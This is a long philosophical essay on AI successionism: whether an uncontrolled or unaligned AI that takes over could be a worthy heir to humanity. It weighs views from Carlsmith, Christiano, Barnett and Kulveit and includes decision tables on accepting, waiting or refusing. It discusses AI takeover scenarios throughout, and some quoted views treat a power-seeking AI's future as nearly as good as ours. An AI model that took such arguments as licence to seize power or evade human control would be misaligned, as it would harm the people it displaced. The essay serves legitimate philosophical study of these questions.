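Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would want a universe of bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content with an empty one. Classical utilitarians might also disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, so that one group would see another's hedonium as a waste of matter. And if Bob and Sally are both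 complete egoists, Bob wants good things for Bob, which is no use to Sally.

One reason to fear AIs is that reflection might lead them to any goal. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts, whose final goals will depend on how they happen to resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that wrong predictions can alert you to a false belief, but nothing similar alerts you to an odd goal. Carlsmith points out that human minds are also a tangle of makeshift parts, and that nothing corrects our goals either.

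If you took the demand that successors match our values almost exactly seriously enough, you would trust nobody but yourself with the future. You couldn't even trust yourself for long, since you might read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who makes the demand has to explain why our own great-grandchildren would be acceptable.

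A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a related objection. Ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share our exact values and gives each of us a smaller share of power, yet the reader doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He seems right about people, but the comparison is less reassuring about AI, because none of those 8 billion people can remake the galaxy alone.

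Carlsmith doesn't think most people would produce a future as bad as one full of paperclips. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he separates two claims: that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when pursued to an extreme, and that slightly different people would end up with different values after reflection. He suspects the second is false, at least for small variations on one person. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He makes clear that this is a guess.

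He also thinks we may become too pessimistic if we always imagine an AI with a goal as alien as paperclips. An AI might try to be helpful, harmless and honest, but have a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to pursue its aims before the result became terrible.

The answer depends largely on how greedy the successor is and whether it cares at all about what others want. Suppose a ruler can get 99 percent of what she wants from one solar system, and the rest of the galaxy would provide only the last 1 percent. She gives her own wishes 98 percent of the weight and her neighbors' wishes 2 percent. If she keeps the whole galaxy, she scores 98 out of 100. If she keeps one solar system and the rest satisfies her neighbors completely, she scores about 97 from her own wishes and 2 from theirs, for a total of 99. She therefore gives nearly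 everything away, even if her neighbors' values are very different from hers.

A paperclip maximizer with a small concern for others would behave much worse than a successor with the same concern and modest wants, because the last star is worth as much to the maximizer as the first. It might leave one solar system to neighbors who were content with that, but it would take the rest. So a successor with modest wants and a little kindness can safely differ from us more than one that always wants more.

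In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks more closely at kindness by imagining a sect of friendly, law-abiding humans who like paperclips. They buy paperclips with their own money and stack them in their backyards, or in warehouses if they are richer. In a liberal society this is nobody else's business, just like a neighbor's collecting stamps or spending his evenings drunk in front of bad television.

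Carlsmith uses the sect to separate two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments, which nearly every society forbids. The other is that AIs will gain power and use it for things we consider worthless. If they did so lawfully and peacefully, it is much less clear that liberal principles would give us grounds to stop them. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be anything like his sect.

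He thinks that being nice means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. Having good aims is not enough, since a utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn our bodies into hedonium. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked Lex Fridman to imagine that slow-moving aliens who had something like factory farming had trapped him in a computer. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman was too nice to slaughter them all to get out, even if he could. Someone who thinks like this would require a successor to treat existing people decently as well as make good use of the galaxies.

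But choosing an heir is harder than deciding whether to tolerate a neighbor. The sect does little harm on an ordinary street, because the other houses contain other things. If every other family died out peacefully and left its house to the sect, the whole street would fill with paperclips. Friendly people would still live there, though, whereas a paperclip maximizer would leave none.

Carlsmith thinks we should spend less time asking who would make the best ruler of the universe. Laws, police, elections and rivals let people with different values live together peacefully, so we rarely find out what our neighbors would do with absolute power. He doesn't think having many powerful AIs would be enough, because they might be AIs that want to make staples or thumbtacks and trade peacefully with one another after everyone else is dead. Some of those with power would have to care about other beings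 and be strong enough to protect them. An approach like his could accept many kinds of imperfect successors, so long as none of them could take everything.

### Our horrified ancestors

Lumpenspace has a different reason for not asking successors to resemble us. He told Shapira that if he were an Australopithecus, an apelike relative of humans that lived millions of years ago, a picture of a modern city or a museum would terrify him. He is very happy that these creatures didn't align us with their values, because he thinks the world would otherwise be more violent and have no art. He therefore thinks we should be suspicious of our own horror at what a superintelligence might do.

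This is a good reason to trust our horror less, but it doesn't show that horrifying things are good. Suppose you think a very strange future is as likely to be good as bad, and you would be horrified by 9 out of 10 of the good ones and all of the bad ones. If one horrifies you, the chance that it is good falls from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Your horror is very weak evidence that the future is bad, but it gives you no reason to think the future is better than you did before.

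Photographs of a city and of a planet on which everything had died might both frighten an Australopithecus, and he would be right about the dead planet. To apply the ancestors argument to paperclips, we would have to know whether a universe full of them is more like the city or the dead planet. People object to the paperclip universe because it contains nobody for whom anything could go well, not because it looks frightening, and the ancestors argument doesn't show that they have overlooked anyone.

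We are glad that our ancestors didn't shape our values, but this isn't very good evidence that we should leave our successors' values unshaped, because we judge by the values we ended up with. A paperclip maximizer would also approve of our failure to align it, because it would otherwise have made fewer paperclips. Almost any successor with goals of its own could likewise approve of not having been aligned.

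Shapira replied that it is fine for morality to change somewhat, but that Lumpenspace accepts a complete break. Many past societies condemned homosexuality, and their members would dislike our tolerance of it. But Shapira guesses that if you described everything about modern life to all the humans who have ever lived, at least 20 percent would say that we were doing pretty well overall. Lumpenspace thinks most would be horrified. He also questioned the comparison with people from 5,000 years ago, because he expects the gap between us and a superintelligence to be more like the gap between an ant and a human.

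Shapira answered that a chimp-like ancestor wouldn't be horrified by us, because it can't think about what the world should be like in 100 years. Humans can, and he thinks we have crossed an important threshold. Lumpenspace called it an incredible coincidence that the threshold falls exactly where we are. But an animal with no opinion about the future can't have been wrong about it, so apes give us less reason to doubt our own opinions than other humans do.

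Nobody can check the figure of 20 percent, but the idea of a full description is useful. Someone from the distant past who saw a surgeon cut a patient open would probably be horrified, but less so after learning that the surgeon was removing a tumor. Similarly, if our horror at a strange future would fade as we learned more about it, that horror was probably mistaken. Learning more about a paperclip universe wouldn't make it less horrifying, because we would only find more paperclips.

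Shapira's test would admit digital successors whose way of life many humans could come to respect. Its implications for gradual change are less clear. Suppose each generation kept 99 percent of its parents' values and never returned to the ones it dropped. After 100 generations, about 37 percent of the original values would be left, and after 500 generations less than 1 percent. Every parent would see only a slight change, but the first generation would see the eventual result as a break with morality, even though no AI was involved.

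### Preferring our own kind

Some opponents of successionism would accept this gradual change but refuse a much better successor from outside. They don't think humans have to meet a standard to keep the world. A mother doesn't want to exchange her child for another, even if she admits the other is cleverer, kinder and happier. In the same way, these opponents say, we can want humans to continue simply because they are our own kind.

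Apes gradually turned into us, with every generation raising the next. Suppose some apes had instead kept llamas for meat, and the llamas had become wise and good, painlessly sterilized the apes, and taken over the planet. The llamas might be better than we are by any neutral standard, but the apes would still have had a reason to object. Someone who thinks this way can accept very strange descendants, perhaps even digital ones, if each generation cared about the next and endorsed what it was becoming. Moravec welcomed machines as our children, but on this view building a machine isn't enough to make it our descendant.

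The preference for humans is easiest to defend when the newcomers are violent. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines more advanced, presumably conscious aliens who plan to kill us for Earth's resources. The essay suggests that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and that it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. But this shows only that we may defend ourselves, not whether we should refuse successors who would wait until we were gone.

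A defender of humanity also can't justify the preference just by saying that evolution gave it to us, because evolution probably gave us an urge to hurt our rivals too, and most of us try to resist it. She has to add that she still approves of the preference after thinking about it, as most parents approve of loving their children. Approving of it is harder if it would keep a great many happy digital minds from existing.

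She doesn't need the paperclip argument, because she would reject the wise llamas too. The paperclip story may even annoy her, since it can suggest that a machine that made something better than paperclips would be entitled to take over the planet. But if humans were certain to die out anyway, she might want to leave behind a worthy successor rather than paperclips. She would then need a standard for choosing one, as everyone else does, because her loyalty to humans is only a reason to refuse replacement.

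The strongest reply to her is that others can be partial too. If people may pursue their own goals without justifying them by any shared standard, the founders of an AI company may prefer their machines to her grandchildren. An AI may prefer its own kind, or paperclips, and claim every star it can reach. Humans would then keep the Earth only while they were strong enough to hold it. Her position comes close to saying that might makes right, and it would probably lead to the succession she was trying to prevent.

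She can answer that she never meant to offer a rule for everyone. Two mothers who want the last place at a good school can fully understand each other and still each try to get it for her own child. And the AI she is worried about doesn't exist yet, so she can refuse to help build it without wronging it. Her position is consistent, but it gives the founders no reason to stop.

Someone who defends partiality could say that it has limits. A mother may spend her own money on her child, but she may not steal another child's medicine. By the same rule, a paperclip maximizer may not seize the world, and a company may not gamble with everyone's lives without asking them. But the defender would then be relying on a standard she expects others to share, which she had hoped to do without.

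The rule also has the same gap as Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary, because it forbids only force and theft. People might become very fond of their AI companions, have fewer children, and gradually leave everything to the machines in their wills. She would have to accept this succession or object to it for some reason other than how it came about.

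## Should a conditional successionist accept what an uncontrolled AI would build?

A conditional successionist may settle on a standard for worthy successors and never get to apply it. A company could lose control of an AI whose goals nobody chose, and that AI could take over whether or not it met the standard. Seizing power would wrong the people it ruled or killed, whatever came afterwards. But how good the AI's future would be still affects how much the successionist should give up to prevent it.

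### Christiano's plan B

In a 2018 essay Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI to do what people want, considered a future in which the AIs we build spread through the universe and achieve their goals. He thought this could turn out well if the AIs were aligned, meaning that they try to do what we want, or if they had goals of their own that we would be glad to see them achieve. He spent most of his time on the first possibility and called the second a plausible plan B. Forced to guess, he thought plan B might recover 25 percent of the expected value that we lose by building an unaligned AI, but he said that more thought could move the figure to 0 or to more than 90 percent.

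In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano considered a worse case. If we failed at alignment as badly as possible, he said, the loss would be close to 100 percent, though the result probably wouldn't be quite as bad as a barren Earth. This is consistent with the earlier guess, which covers unaligned AIs in general.

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, that gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. An AI with an even chance of being wonderful or worthless is worth 50, which is far too low. An aligned AI easily qualifies, because people who put it in charge don't really give up control.

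Christiano also distinguished an AI that deserves our kindness from an AI whose goals are good. Soares's Ant Queen deserves kindness but does not have good goals. Christiano worried that compassionate people arguing that we should care about the welfare of AIs would, without noticing, also argue that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. This mistake will get easier to make because companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

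People who trust AIs to choose well often think of them as our children and imagine them spreading through the universe, making their own strange sort of art. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange sort of profit-making. He considered neither comparison accurate, and he objected to people using a comparison to settle a very complicated question about machines and morality.

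### Giving the keys to simulated aliens

Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He finds the golden rule compelling, even toward people who can do nothing for him in return, and he would be uneasy if the people of Earth harmed the people of Alpha Centauri for their own gain. He suggested that if alignment turns out to be difficult, our relationship with an unaligned AI may resemble our relationship with aliens. We have the power because we got here first, and he thought we might do better to let someone else have the universe than to run a serious risk that nobody gets it.

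To make the comparison as close as possible, he described a way of building an AI that he called implausible:

1. Simulate something like the Earth on a computer.
2. Keep waiting, and restart if necessary, until evolution produces intelligent creatures with a civilization.
3. When they are slightly less mature than we are, show them the real world.
4. Hand them the keys.

The creatures live in computers, so they might think 1,000 times as fast as we do, and they would soon overtake us. They would also have less to fear from an ecological disaster, and they could keep up better with any AI they built.

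Suppose 1,000 civilizations each face a 10 percent chance of extinction. About 100 die out if they all take that risk, but none do if they all follow Christiano's plan. Under the plan, each ends up running the world of another civilization that simulated it, an outcome Christiano called an interstellar shuffle.

A selfish civilization could cheat by keeping its own planet and accepting another from a more generous one. So Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilizations first and releasing only those that would hand over their own world rather than risk extinction. If only one in ten passed, finding one would take about ten times the resources. He also argued that even people who don't care about fairness to aliens have a reason to share, because they may be inside somebody else's simulation themselves, and refusing could keep them there.

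Even if all this works, it supports accepting a very unusual kind of AI. The simulated creatures evolved, lived together, and showed under testing that they would treat strangers decently. An AI that escapes from a software company has done none of this. Christiano still strongly preferred aligned AI to any unaligned AI, even one that was probably good, because people with an aligned AI can think for longer before doing anything irreversible.

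One reader of the essay objected that the aliens would be running simulations too. If we ran theirs in full, we could hand power only to civilizations that used less computing than we do. To avoid that limit, we would have to predict what the aliens would do without seeing it, which the reader thought might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that we could rerun the simulation under many different conditions and get some of the aliens to explain the others. That would help, but it relies on the explainers being honest with us.

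Another reader said that the simulated creatures would be good successors only because their values were rather like ours, and concluded that an unaligned AI is valuable when it is in fact aligned. The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano calls an AI "aligned" only if it is trying to do what its operators want, and a kind alien isn't trying to do that. But the reader was right that we need some values of our own to call anything a good successor, which is a much bigger problem for unconditional successionists than for Christiano.

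A third reader wrote that paperclip maximizers aren't unrealistic, just "not really that bad." He very much didn't want the machine to kill anyone, but he could be happy that a civilization, even an extinct one, had left a permanent mark on the universe. This reason doesn't depend on the machine being more capable than we are, since a stupid machine can leave a permanent mark. He guessed that he would value the flourishing of a paperclip maximizer less than that of our distant descendants, "but not by much." Christiano had met the view a few times among futurists and thought it was rare. He replied that if paperclips are halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding them is still nearly as important. The reader could answer that they might be 99 percent of the way to flourishing, and we can't determine which figure is right by arguing about machines.

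Someone else thought that an AI that cares about nothing valuable could be much worse than extinction alone. If we killed ourselves with nuclear weapons, the stars would remain for any aliens who might use them well. If such an AI spread through space, it would take the stars from them.

### Value that nobody aims for

Responding to a reader who hoped to learn more about which futures contain good experiences, Christiano said he thought an AI's preferences mattered far more than its experiences. Even if an AI wanted some kind of object and those objects turned out to be conscious, he wouldn't expect much value from them, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good.

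Matthew Barnett (2024) is more hopeful about what unaligned AIs would build. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues from total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On that view, he says, it doesn't matter in itself whether AIs share human preferences, so aligning them looks roughly neutral unless aligned AIs would produce more well-being. He considers two reasons to think they would and finds both weak.

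The first is that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Barnett sees no reason to think so. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness has probably arisen more than once without anyone intending it. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and aligned and unaligned AIs could process it in the same way. Achieving a goal that looks silly can still satisfy whoever holds it. Barnett doesn't find a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch any nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip.

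The second reason is that aligned AIs would be more likely to create happy beings on purpose, because some humans want that. But few humans are total utilitarians. People breed animals in large numbers mostly for food, and they would rather leave a forest alone than replace it with computers full of happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Any happiness among the AIs would then be a by-product of the economy, as it might be under unaligned AIs.

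He concludes that aligning AI has unclear value for a total utilitarian, and in the comments he estimated a more than 30 percent chance that it does harm from that viewpoint. He still supports alignment work because it would protect the people alive when powerful AI arrives.

The strongest reply takes up Christiano's point about trying. A commenter called Ryan argued that almost all the value in the future will come from beings who set out to create it, because a computer designed to run wonderful lives will produce far more of them than a computer designed to run a factory. Suppose computers produce, say, 1,000 times as much well-being when they are designed for it. If a civilization uses only 1 percent of its computers this way, they produce about ten times as much well-being as all the others combined. The question is then who would devote that 1 percent, and Barnett's observation that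 most humans wouldn't does little to answer it.

Ryan also thought the people who cared could get more than their share. If 90 percent of the wealth belongs to people competing for status, they may want land on Earth, or the prettiest stars, and sell the computing power cheaply to the other 10 percent. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself blissful produces just as much happiness whether its reasons are selfish or altruistic. That is true of each AI, but Ryan expected selfish beings to create far fewer new beings, so fewer would exist to enjoy anything.

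Another commenter, Rohin, used a simple model to explain why someone should prefer humans even if nobody knows which values are common among AIs. The model has a million possible sets of values, one of which is his. Humans hold 1,000 of these sets in equal shares, including his, because he is human. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. His values therefore have a weight of one in 1,000 among humans and, on average, one in 1,000,000 in the AI. From his point of view, humans are 1,000 times better, even though hardly any of them agree with him.

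The model depends on the AI drawing its values from scratch, which Barnett doesn't expect. Because AIs learn from human writing, he thinks that even unaligned ones will pick up something close to our moral concepts. If the AI copied half its values at random from the human 1,000 and drew the rest from the million, the weight on Rohin's values would be about one in 2,000, and the human advantage would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of two. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much of our morality AIs learn in training, and neither Barnett nor Rohin can derive that from utilitarianism.

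Barnett also asked whether Rohin worried as much about ordinary children, since the next generation will have different values too. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. Rohin agreed that it would be bad if our descendants believed that glory came only from war. But he expects future humans' values to stay closer to his than an AI's would, because he shares far more background with them.

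Barnett and Rohin meant different things by "unaligned." Barnett meant the AIs we would get if all alignment researchers quit tomorrow. Companies would still train their AIs to be useful and agreeable, and he compared the results to employees, who don't share all their employer's aims but are mostly docile and fit in. Rohin thought such an outcome might count as fairly successful alignment. A conditional successionist who is impressed by Barnett's case should notice that the AIs he describes are more like slightly unsatisfactory colleagues than like the smiley-face machine, and that an AI nobody could control might resemble neither.

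### An insurance policy against extinction

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) suggested preparing artificial successors in case climate change or a pandemic wiped us out. Erler's reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, compares the plan to an insurance policy. Lavazza and Vilaça consider human extinction a tragedy, but they suggest that a superintelligent AI that ended humanity might be a reasonably satisfactory successor, even if not an ideal one, depending on what it was like.

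Erler grants that this is conceivable but thinks it unlikely in the standard accounts of how such an AI would go wrong. In these accounts, a powerful AI, typically one that isn't conscious, pursues a goal we gave it in a way we never imagined. For example, it might give everybody cancer to find a cure as quickly as possible. Its designers meant it to be an effective tool and never tried to make it valuable in itself, so Erler sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

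The argument from design isn't conclusive. Consciousness evolved without anyone intending it, and Barnett could say that the AI might be conscious by accident too. But Lavazza and Vilaça want a successor to have several good qualities, and the AI would need to acquire all of them by accident. An AI that infects billions of people because it misread an instruction also seems unlikely to treat the beings it creates with much care.

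Erler also objects to the insurance policy on the grounds that a rogue AI that causes human extinction may destroy the successors we prepared, since they would be using computing resources that the AI would want for itself if Bostrom is right. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the successors might be ready in time to fight back. Erler answers that if we had friendly AIs that could defeat a rogue one, we could presumably use them to save humanity as well. The policy would therefore work after a pandemic but not after an extinction caused by an AI.

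Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that their successors might feel nothing. They even suggest that these unfeeling machines could carry on our lives if they kept our memories, beliefs and plans. Erler doesn't find the idea incoherent, but he thinks few of us would choose extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we could become brilliant pianists or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He has similar doubts about a world much like Bostrom's Disneyland with no children, run by programs such as DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero. He would find the proposal much more attractive if the successors were conscious, which makes it urgent to learn how to build and recognize conscious machines.

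### "Some succession" and "this succession"

In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has left. Philosophers took the name from early castles, which often had a bailey, a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard where people lived, and a motte, a steep mound with a tower. The defenders retreated to the motte when attacked and came back down afterwards.

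In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit complains of the gap between the safe claim that some succession could be good and the bold claim that the succession now coming is good. A person can move from the first claim to the second without being dishonest. For example, she might be persuaded by Shiller's writing on happy artificial creatures and then go to work for a company that is racing to build a different kind of AI.

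Much of the philosophical work on successors supports only the safe claim. Shiller's creatures have the traits we choose for them, and Christiano's aliens have passed a test. Someone who accepts both arguments still needs a separate reason to think well of an AI that got out of control, and Barnett is unusual in trying to supply one. In the discussion of his essay, Rohin accused him of the same maneuver, for hinting that we shouldn't slow AI down and then saying that his main thesis was merely that the value of alignment is uncertain. Barnett denied it. He opposes a pause mainly because he thinks powerful AI could make people alive now much richer and longer-lived, a reason that doesn't depend on unaligned AIs being good.

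Kulveit gives several reasons for not handing over to AI yet. Individual humans could become much smarter and wiser, and humanity as a whole could improve even more. If that wiser humanity thought about it and chose to hand over, that would be very different from losing out to competitive pressure today. We also don't fully understand consciousness or value, so we might destroy something without knowing what it was. And he thinks people alive now have no right to decide for everyone who might come later.

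A conditional successionist could accept the first two reasons. She might hesitate over the third, because a decision never to hand over, unlike a delay, would also bind everybody who came later.

One of Barnett's commenters made a similar case for waiting, arguing that even a total utilitarian who thinks aligned and unaligned AIs are about equally valuable should want alignment. If AIs turned out to matter morally and to be worth spreading, the commenter said, we could still let them spread later. Barnett objected that this is an advantage only if you trust the people who would decide later. During the wait, everyone alive today will grow old and die, and a new generation with other values will inherit the choice. Waiting therefore has drawbacks, which we can weigh against its benefits.

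### Accepting, waiting and refusing

The figures in this example are invented. A successor that meets a successionist's standard makes a future worth 100 units, and one that fails it makes a future worth nothing. If humans never hand over control, their future is worth 30 units.

A conditional successionist can accept the AI now, refuse it permanently, or wait. If she waits, she spends some decades developing a test that shows whether an AI meets her standard, then accepts the AI if it passes and refuses it if it doesn't. During those decades there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value.

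If *q* is the chance that the AI meets her standard, accepting is worth 100*q* on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (100*q* + 30(1 − *q*)) = 27 + 63*q*. The last two columns of the table each change one assumption. In one, the test is right only 80 percent of the time, and in the other, the chance of disaster while waiting is 50 percent.

| Chance that the AI meets the standard | Accept now | Refuse | Wait (10% risk, perfect test) | Wait (10% risk, test right 80% of the time) | Wait (50% risk, perfect test) |
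|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 30 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 40 | 33 | 22 |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | 52 | 44 | 29 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
| 80% | 80 | 30 | 77 | 66 | 43 |

With a perfect test and a 10 percent risk, she should refuse if the chance is below about 5 percent, accept if it is above about 73 percent, and wait if it is in between. With the weaker test, waiting is best only between about 15 and 49 percent. Waiting for an uninformative test would be pointless, because she would run the risk and then face the same decision.

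A higher risk has a similar effect. Once the chance of disaster passes about 41 percent, waiting is never the best choice, even with a perfect test. She should then accept if the AI has more than a 30 percent chance of being good enough, and refuse if it has less. This is why people who agree about the value of possible successors can disagree sharply about a pause. The last column applies for someone who expects war or a reckless competitor during the delay, and the fourth applies for someone who expects a few quiet decades of research.

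The example gives a failed successor a value of zero. The reader who worried about aliens would give a negative value to a worthless AI that spreads through the galaxy, and so would anyone who expects it to use workers that suffer. If that outcome is worth −50, accepting is better than refusing only if the AI has more than a 53 percent chance of being good enough, and better than waiting to run a perfect test only if that chance is above 89 percent.

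The chance that an AI meets her conditions also depends on how many she sets. Suppose she gives an AI a 60 percent chance of being conscious, a 30 percent chance of caring about others, and a 50 percent chance of keeping those values as it grows more powerful. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 9 percent. Someone who requires only consciousness would use 60 percent for the same machine and should accept it at once, while someone who requires all three should refuse.

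Christiano guesses that plan B would recover 25 percent of the lost value, which is not the same as a 25 percent probability that an AI meets a standard. If we treat it as one, accepting is worth 25, refusing is worth 30, and waiting with a perfect test is worth about 43.

Once an AI is out of control, a conditional successionist can't act on her estimate of what it will build, because nobody is asking for her permission. Such estimates matter earlier, when people decide how much risk of losing control to take. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would probably build something splendid will take more of that risk than someone who expects it to build something worthless.

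### What anyone could check today

Evidence about existing AI systems could change the chance in the first column. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so they have to start from a theory. One is global workspace theory, which Tomasik's character Brian relied on and which equates consciousness with broadcasting a result throughout the mind. Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model as it runs, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, so they can look for a workspace there and could in principle find one.

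How much finding one should raise our confidence that a model is conscious depends on how likely the theory is to be true. Someone who gives the theory a 40 percent chance, and who thinks no other plausible theory would count today's models as conscious, should be at most 40 percent confident that the model is conscious, however clear the discovery is. The discovery also wouldn't show whether the model's experiences were pleasant, which most conditional successionists would want to know.

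Rohin gave a reason to doubt that AIs would feel pleasure or pain. Animals learn as they live, so a burn has to hurt when the animal touches the fire. But a language model produces an answer, and a separate procedure then adjusts the model to make better answers more likely, without the model ever receiving its score. If pain exists to teach an animal while it is acting, a model trained this way may not need it. Rohin put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20 percent, and called the number very made up. Barnett thinks the pressures that made animals conscious could also apply to AIs, especially robots that have to cope with the physical world.

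Asking AIs whether they are conscious is no help at the moment. Kulveit noted in 2025 that developers often instruct their AIs to deny being conscious. Meanwhile, the AI characters that spread by attracting users' attention and money tend to claim to be conscious, because people look after characters that do. In both cases, something other than experience explains the answer. An AI that learned to talk from human writing would also know how conscious beings describe themselves.

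Values are easier to study. Mazeika's tests showed that larger models choose more consistently between outcomes. Researchers can also check whether a model's answers stay the same when they reword the question, train it further, or replace it with the next version. If its apparent concern for others vanished after a month of unrelated training, a successionist who requires stable values would have evidence that the model lacks them.

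A model that passed would have shown only how it chooses when people are watching and the stakes are small. Barnett guesses that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, is already more utilitarian than the average person in some meaningful sense. But what a model says about ethics may not match what it would do if it controlled a galaxy. An AI can also become much more persuasive without becoming wiser. Kulveit notes that some people had already given money and loyalty to characters running on ChatGPT 4o, a later OpenAI model, though hardly anybody would want it to run the future.

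The AI that a successionist has to judge is also different from the AIs that researchers can study, because it has escaped control. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of advanced AIs care about people, and that the caring ones would seize power 1 percent of the time and the others 20 percent of the time. If an AI does seize power, the chance that it is one of the caring ones is about 7 percent. The chance isn't zero, because a caring AI might still take over, perhaps to stop a war. But even someone with good evidence that most AIs are kind should be much less confident that an AI that seized power is kind.
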